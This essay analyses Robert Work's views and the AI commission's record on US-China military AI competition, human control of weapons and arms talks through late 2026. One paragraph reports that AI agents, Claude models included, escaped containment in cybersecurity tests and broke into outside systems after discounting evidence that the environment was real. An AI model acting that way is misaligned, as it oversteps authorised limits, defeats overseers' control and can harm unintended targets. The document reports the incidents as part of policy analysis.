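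Washington adopted the commission's recommendations piecemeal. Congress had already moved the AI center under the deputy secretary of defense, and 19 of the recommendations were law by late April 2021, according to Malloy (2021), in *Can the US win the AI race with China?* Groen, the center's director, said the Pentagon was already working on about half of the nearly 100 that concerned the military. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the center into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, but it didn't give the new office Rickover-like control over the services.

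The armed forces missed the 2025 target by most standards. *Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, September 2025) found that the vast majority of American forces had yet to integrate advanced AI. Only 82 programs used the Pentagon's faster route for buying software between its introduction in 2020 and March 2025. The paper was also still calling for a dedicated innovation fund of 1 percent of the defense budget, five years after Work proposed one for AI.

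Adoption then sped up. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told Congress in May 2026 that more than 1.2 million people had used the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models. Stanley runs the office that provides it. The rapid uptake suggests that the bureaucracy can move quickly when its leaders insist, as Work had argued, though access to a chatbot doesn't make a unit ready to fight with AI.

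### Offset-X

Schmidt set up the Special Competitive Studies Project in 2021 to carry on the commission's work, and Work joined its board of advisers. The project's first general report, in September 2022, called 2025 to 2030 the critical years in the contest with China, according to Roll Call's *High-tech competition with China should be focus, report urges* (2022). A month later, the project's staff published a military strategy called Offset-X, which Work and Schmidt promoted in an article for The Atlantic. In the project's *SCSP’s Defense Panel Releases Interim Panel Report*, Work recommended the strategy to Congress as a framework for future defense budgets.

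Offset-X responds to the same threat Work describes in his account of system destruction warfare. Its first proposal, set out in the Special Competitive Studies Project's *The Future of Conflict and the New Requirements of Defense* (2022), is to spread American forces into small units that share data but can still make decisions when they lose contact with headquarters. Large numbers of cheap drones would scout for them and absorb enemy fire. Machines would process data and do the most dangerous jobs, while people would handle work that depends on context and intuition. The project's staff chose the name "Offset-X" over "Fourth Offset" partly because they expected any advantage to be temporary.

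Offset-X counts on the openness of American society and its alliances as well as technology. In 19FortyFive, James Holmes, a professor at the Naval War College, asked what "concrete military deliverable" would come from openness. He contrasted Offset-X with earlier offsets, which used one technology to counter another, so planners could roughly predict the results. Supporters of Offset-X can point to junior officers who use their own judgment when communications fail, but the United States already had that advantage.

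By 2025 every service had a concept for dispersed operations, though some, including the Army's from 2018, predated Offset-X and can't be credited to it. Lyons and colleagues thought progress was "far too slow and uneven", but they work for the organization that proposed Offset-X and have an interest in its wider adoption. The most striking result came from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which used AI to find and engage targets with about 1 percent of the usual number of people, but few other units had copied it.

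### The balance in late 2026

The strongest public models in December 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's model first (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, November 2026). The best Chinese models are some months behind, and the leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. So China did not surpass the United States by 2025, which Work said it planned to do. But he was right that the United States couldn't expect a long lead in a technology that everyone could study.

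Some of China's progress comes from copying. One method is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its figures don't show how much the exchanges improved their models. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for stealing confidential files about the company's AI technology. Both cases support Work's warning that stolen data saves China time. Copying can narrow a gap, but it is a poor way to get ahead because it depends on having a stronger competitor to copy.

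The American lead is much larger in **computing power**. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more power for the same work. The estimate compares only two sites, so the national gap could be larger or smaller.

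This suggests the commission was right to give hardware extra weight. It had also recommended that Washington and its allies restrict sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, and the United States began doing so on a large scale in October 2022. Work's emphasis was different, and in April 2021 he advised limiting export controls because they could put off allies. His warning about Taiwan still applies, since the island's factories make most of the world's advanced chips.

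**Military use.** The United States has now used AI in a major war. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran since February 2026. Maven had more than 50,000 users, and Stanley said it had cut targeting times "from days into seconds". His figures measure speed and volume but not accuracy, and he was asking Congress to support a wider rollout.

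The dispute over a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab is mainly about accuracy. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which supplies the Maven software, says there is no evidence that it was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. If outdated intelligence was the cause, faster software would only have made the strike happen sooner.

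The war is also limited as evidence about China. Iran could not attack American networks the way Work expects the PLA to, although Stanley reported that Iranian drones and missiles had struck at commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

Public evidence about the PLA mostly concerns equipment it has displayed or ordered. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, it showed drones designed to fly with crewed fighters, large uncrewed submarines and ground robots. Reuters reported the following month that the state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a vehicle, running on DeepSeek's AI, that could drive itself on support missions at 50 kilometers per hour. Neither the parade nor the report shows how many such systems are in service or how they would perform against jamming. The United States is ahead in demonstrated use, partly because it has been at war while the PLA has not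 fought a major war since 1979. Work said in 2018 that the balance might not become clear until a conflict, and that is still true of the Chinese side.

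## What has Work said about norms and talks with China on military AI?

Work has said little about negotiating with China over military AI, and his fullest answer was skeptical. In October 2018 Strategic Studies Quarterly asked him about the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which governments had been holding since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. He said there might be some basic norms that "should be created", particularly for general AI, but he doubted that even these were feasible.

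His reasons were that progress toward smarter weapons and decision aids "cannot be stopped" and that their true capabilities stay hidden until someone uses them. The second reason is stronger, because two missiles can look identical even when only one runs software that picks its own targets, and an update can turn one into the other. The first proves less, because governments can restrict one use of a technology without stopping the technology itself. For example, a 1995 protocol to the same convention bans lasers designed to blind people, though armies use lasers for many other purposes.

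Since then, the power of AI companies has become another obstacle. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading companies can change global security faster than states can write rules. A treaty between governments would have to cover decisions that companies now make.

### Narrow and general AI

Work thought that much of the public worry about AI weapons came from confusing narrow AI with general AI. He defined narrow AI as a machine's ability to create courses of action and choose among them "to perform an assigned task". His example was a self-parking car, which calculates many ways into the space and picks one but can't decide to drive somewhere else. He defined general AI as AI that sets its own goals, learns from them and changes them.

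He said the Pentagon neither wanted nor was pursuing general AI weapons. No commander would want a weapon that decided what to attack and then changed the target. Commanders would rather assign a target and let the weapon find the best way to hit it, as they already do with "fire and forget" missiles.

Computer scientists usually define general AI differently, as AI that can do a wide range of tasks. The difference hardly mattered in 2018, when no system had that range. The AI agents of 2026 can write software, do research and plan long projects, but they are narrow by Work's definition because they normally start from a task that a person has given them.

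Yet they can do what Work said no commander would accept. Ben Hayum writes in CNAS's *Sovereign Agents* that in summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic described its own cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Testers had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and broke into outside systems, still pursuing their assigned task but against targets nobody had meant to give them.

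Work's distinction still describes what commanders want, but it no longer separates safe systems from dangerous ones. It would be more useful to ask how much a machine may decide between human instructions. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the NSCAI's final report, comes close to this. It says that a weapon operating for a long time in a city might need more frequent human authorization than a similar one underwater or in space, where there are fewer people and conditions are more predictable.

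### Human control

Work has described American policy on human control as stricter than it is. In 2018 he said the Pentagon would always seek to have "a human in the loop" for lethal decisions. In March 2021 he told a House hearing that a human would always make decisions over human life, according to the transcript in the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He cited the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. But the directive requires only that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so a person doesn't have to approve every shot.

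The commission wrote more precisely that once a human has authorized an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon can complete the later steps alone. It called a rule requiring human approval of every step "neither realistic nor desirable". Work's "always" is therefore accurate for the decision to begin an attack but less so for the later steps, especially if the human has approved a group of targets and the weapon chooses among them.

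On 28 April 2021 Work published his own proposals in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. CNAS presented the seven principles as a way to use autonomy in war while preserving human judgment and responsibility. An armed force can adopt such principles by itself, so they avoid the enforcement problem that had troubled him in 2018. He later told reporters on a call that Western militaries weren't designing autonomous weapons "to supplant the human decision-maker", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits*.

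### The dangers he did see

Work doubted norms even though he considered the competition dangerous. Because he believes missile warfare rewards the side that fires first, he told Strategic Studies Quarterly that China's emphasis on doing so makes "crisis instability more acute". A crisis is unstable when at least one side would gain enough from striking first to be tempted.

Work also raised other people's worry that a warning system might misinterpret what it observes. He thought this was "not much different" from the old problem of humans piecing together whether an attack was under way, but admitted that "we do not have all the answers yet".

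The Cold War partly supports his view. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. But Petrov had a few minutes to doubt the warning. The NSCAI expected AI to speed up war and leave less time to calm a crisis. The two dangers Work described also make each other worse, since a government that expects to lose by waiting has less reason to use those minutes to check the warning.

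### What the commission recommended

The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. Governments hadn't agreed on a definition, and inspectors would have needed access at short notice to the code inside weapons. It also expected any promises from Russia and China to be "empty ones". It did want to lower the risk of accidental war, and proposed:

- a public American statement that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, with similar commitments from Russia and China
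- a dialogue with China on AI and crisis stability, attended by military, diplomatic and security officials, like the one Washington already had with Russia
- eventually, an agreement on how autonomous systems should behave around one another, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union
- "automated escalation tripwires", which would keep systems from escalating a conflict in certain situations without human intervention

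The commission conceded that nobody could verify the nuclear promises either, but argued that they could still help, because countries would have less reason to automate nuclear launch if they were confident their rivals hadn't. It called this a "classic prisoner's dilemma", which is the wrong model. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so a promise nobody can check is worth very little.

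The commission's argument fits an assurance game, in which each side would rather keep humans in charge as long as the other does, and automates only out of fear. A promise can reduce that fear. Nuclear launch probably does work this way for most governments, since a machine that starts a nuclear war by mistake also destroys its owner. Autonomous weapons on the battlefield are closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that secretly kept them despite a ban would gain an advantage. This difference is a better reason than the commission gave for seeking a promise on nuclear launch while opposing a ban on autonomous weapons.

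A promise does less to restrain a government that has reasons to automate nuclear launch. The commission pointed out that some leaders might trust machines more than officers to carry out a launch order. It cited reports that Russia had once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch, and said Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to say that China would make the commitment.

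According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, the commission's passage on escalation echoed what arms control experts had told its representatives in November 2020. The commission credited the idea for the incidents agreement to a CNAS paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre.

### What Work said for himself

Work repeated the nuclear recommendation at the House hearing on 12 March 2021, when Representative Ro Khanna asked about human control of defense decisions. He said the United States should declare that machines would never have the authority to order a preemptive nuclear strike, and should "enter in discussions with all of our rivals" to see if they would agree. He presented this as the commission's position ("We also make a clear recommendation"). It was narrower than the written recommendation, which covered every use of nuclear weapons.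 A pledge limited to preemptive strikes would allow a "dead hand", which is meant for retaliation.

At the Pentagon briefing four weeks later, Work did not call for talks with China. When a reporter asked him about the human element and the use of AI in weapons, he talked about the AI stack and Huawei. He also treated international standards as part of the competition, saying that China was working with Russia on AI standards that would favor their kind of technology. But he said he was "fully behind" the commission's recommendations, according to Rev's transcript, so taken at his word, he supported the dialogue with China.

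His view had changed less than this suggests. In 2018 he doubted that anyone could enforce norms on AI, and in 2021 his commission still called arms control for AI weapons "technically unverifiable". He had added support for a promise that might be useful without enforcement. He doesn't appear to have argued for a separate dialogue with China in his own name. At an Atlantic Council event on 29 April 2021, the day after his principles came out, he described what Malloy reported as an "existential" struggle with China over AI.

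### Can a country compete to win and still talk?

A country can compete to win and still hold talks with its rival. Washington and Moscow made the Incidents at Sea Agreement during the Cold War, and the NSCAI recalled that in the 1970s the United States gave the Soviet Union the technology for locks that prevent the unauthorized arming of nuclear weapons. Such measures made accidents less likely without giving the other side an advantage in battle. The commission wasn't sure AI had an equivalent, because a technique that makes an AI weapon less likely to escalate a conflict by accident may also make it a better weapon.

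Talks are harder when the competition itself creates the danger. The commission warned that the race for battlefield advantage could push states to field untested systems and leave less time for human oversight. Work asked for constant testing, but his campaign for faster adoption adds to that pressure. In 2018 he also advised the United States to keep some weapons secret for use in wartime, but a useful discussion of crisis stability requires each side to reveal something about how its systems would react.

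Both countries also plan to attack each other's sensors and command links. A government whose warning satellites have been disabled can't easily tell whether a nuclear strike is coming. Talks limited to autonomous weapons would not cover this danger, though it follows from Work's account of how China would fight.

### Will the PLA talk?

Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, raised a more practical objection in 2022. In CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, he disclosed that while he worked at the Pentagon, it twice asked the PLA to discuss AI risk, and both times the PLA refused to put the subject on the agenda.

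Meanwhile, Chinese officials were publicly calling for such talks. Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel, had written in The New York Times in 2020 that the two countries would need more rules, including on AI. Allen thought China had little incentive to follow through, because it gained a good reputation by asking for dialogue and the United States was already publishing its own safety measures without getting anything in return. He added that China's foreign ministry could not substitute for the PLA, which belongs to the party, not the government.

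Allen still thought the talks were worth pursuing. Even if the Pentagon made its own AI perfectly safe, a Chinese warning system could wrongly report an American attack and set off a "counterattack" that started a war. To change China's incentives, the commission had suggested an international pressure campaign if Beijing refused the nuclear commitment. That would make refusal harder, though it could also make the talks look like another contest to win. Xi leads both the party and the state, so a promise from him covers the PLA whichever ministry negotiates it, though his officers would still have to work out the details.

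Unofficial talks have continued throughout, though the participants can't commit their governments to anything. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have brought together American and Chinese experts since October 2019, as Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, said at a Brookings (2025) event. Members of both delegations wrote *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* together. The two teams also publish parallel lists of definitions. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) gained nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. This work is slow, but it matters because disagreement over definitions was one of the commission's reasons for rejecting a treaty.

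### What the two governments have done

Work doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the official talks since 2024, so they can only be compared with what he and the commission had asked for earlier. The two governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, with a foreign ministry official leading the Chinese side. It produced no agreement and fell well short of the standing dialogue with military officials that the commission wanted. A month later, according to The Washington Times (2024), White House official Tarun Chhabra said China did not share the American position that autonomous systems should be kept out of nuclear launch decisions.

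China's position then moved quickly. When Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House said they had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This comes closest to what the commission requested. It is also broader than Work's version at the House hearing, which covered only preemptive strikes. The United States had already made a public commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The Lima statement includes no means of verification, as the commission had expected, and it doesn't bind Russia.

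In April 2025 the new Trump administration had not yet said whether it would continue the AI talks, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

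The dialogue could become what the commission asked for if PLA officers take part. The channel lets the governments talk after something has gone wrong, whereas the proposed incidents agreement would set rules in advance for how, say, American and Chinese drones should behave when they meet. A channel could still help expose a false alarm if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

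Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In its account, quoted by Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

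Bessent's version could mean that a human must approve every step in an attack, a requirement the commission rejected and one that goes beyond anything it or Work sought. It could also mean only that a commander must give the order to begin, which is already American policy. Without a written text, neither government can hold the other to the stricter reading.
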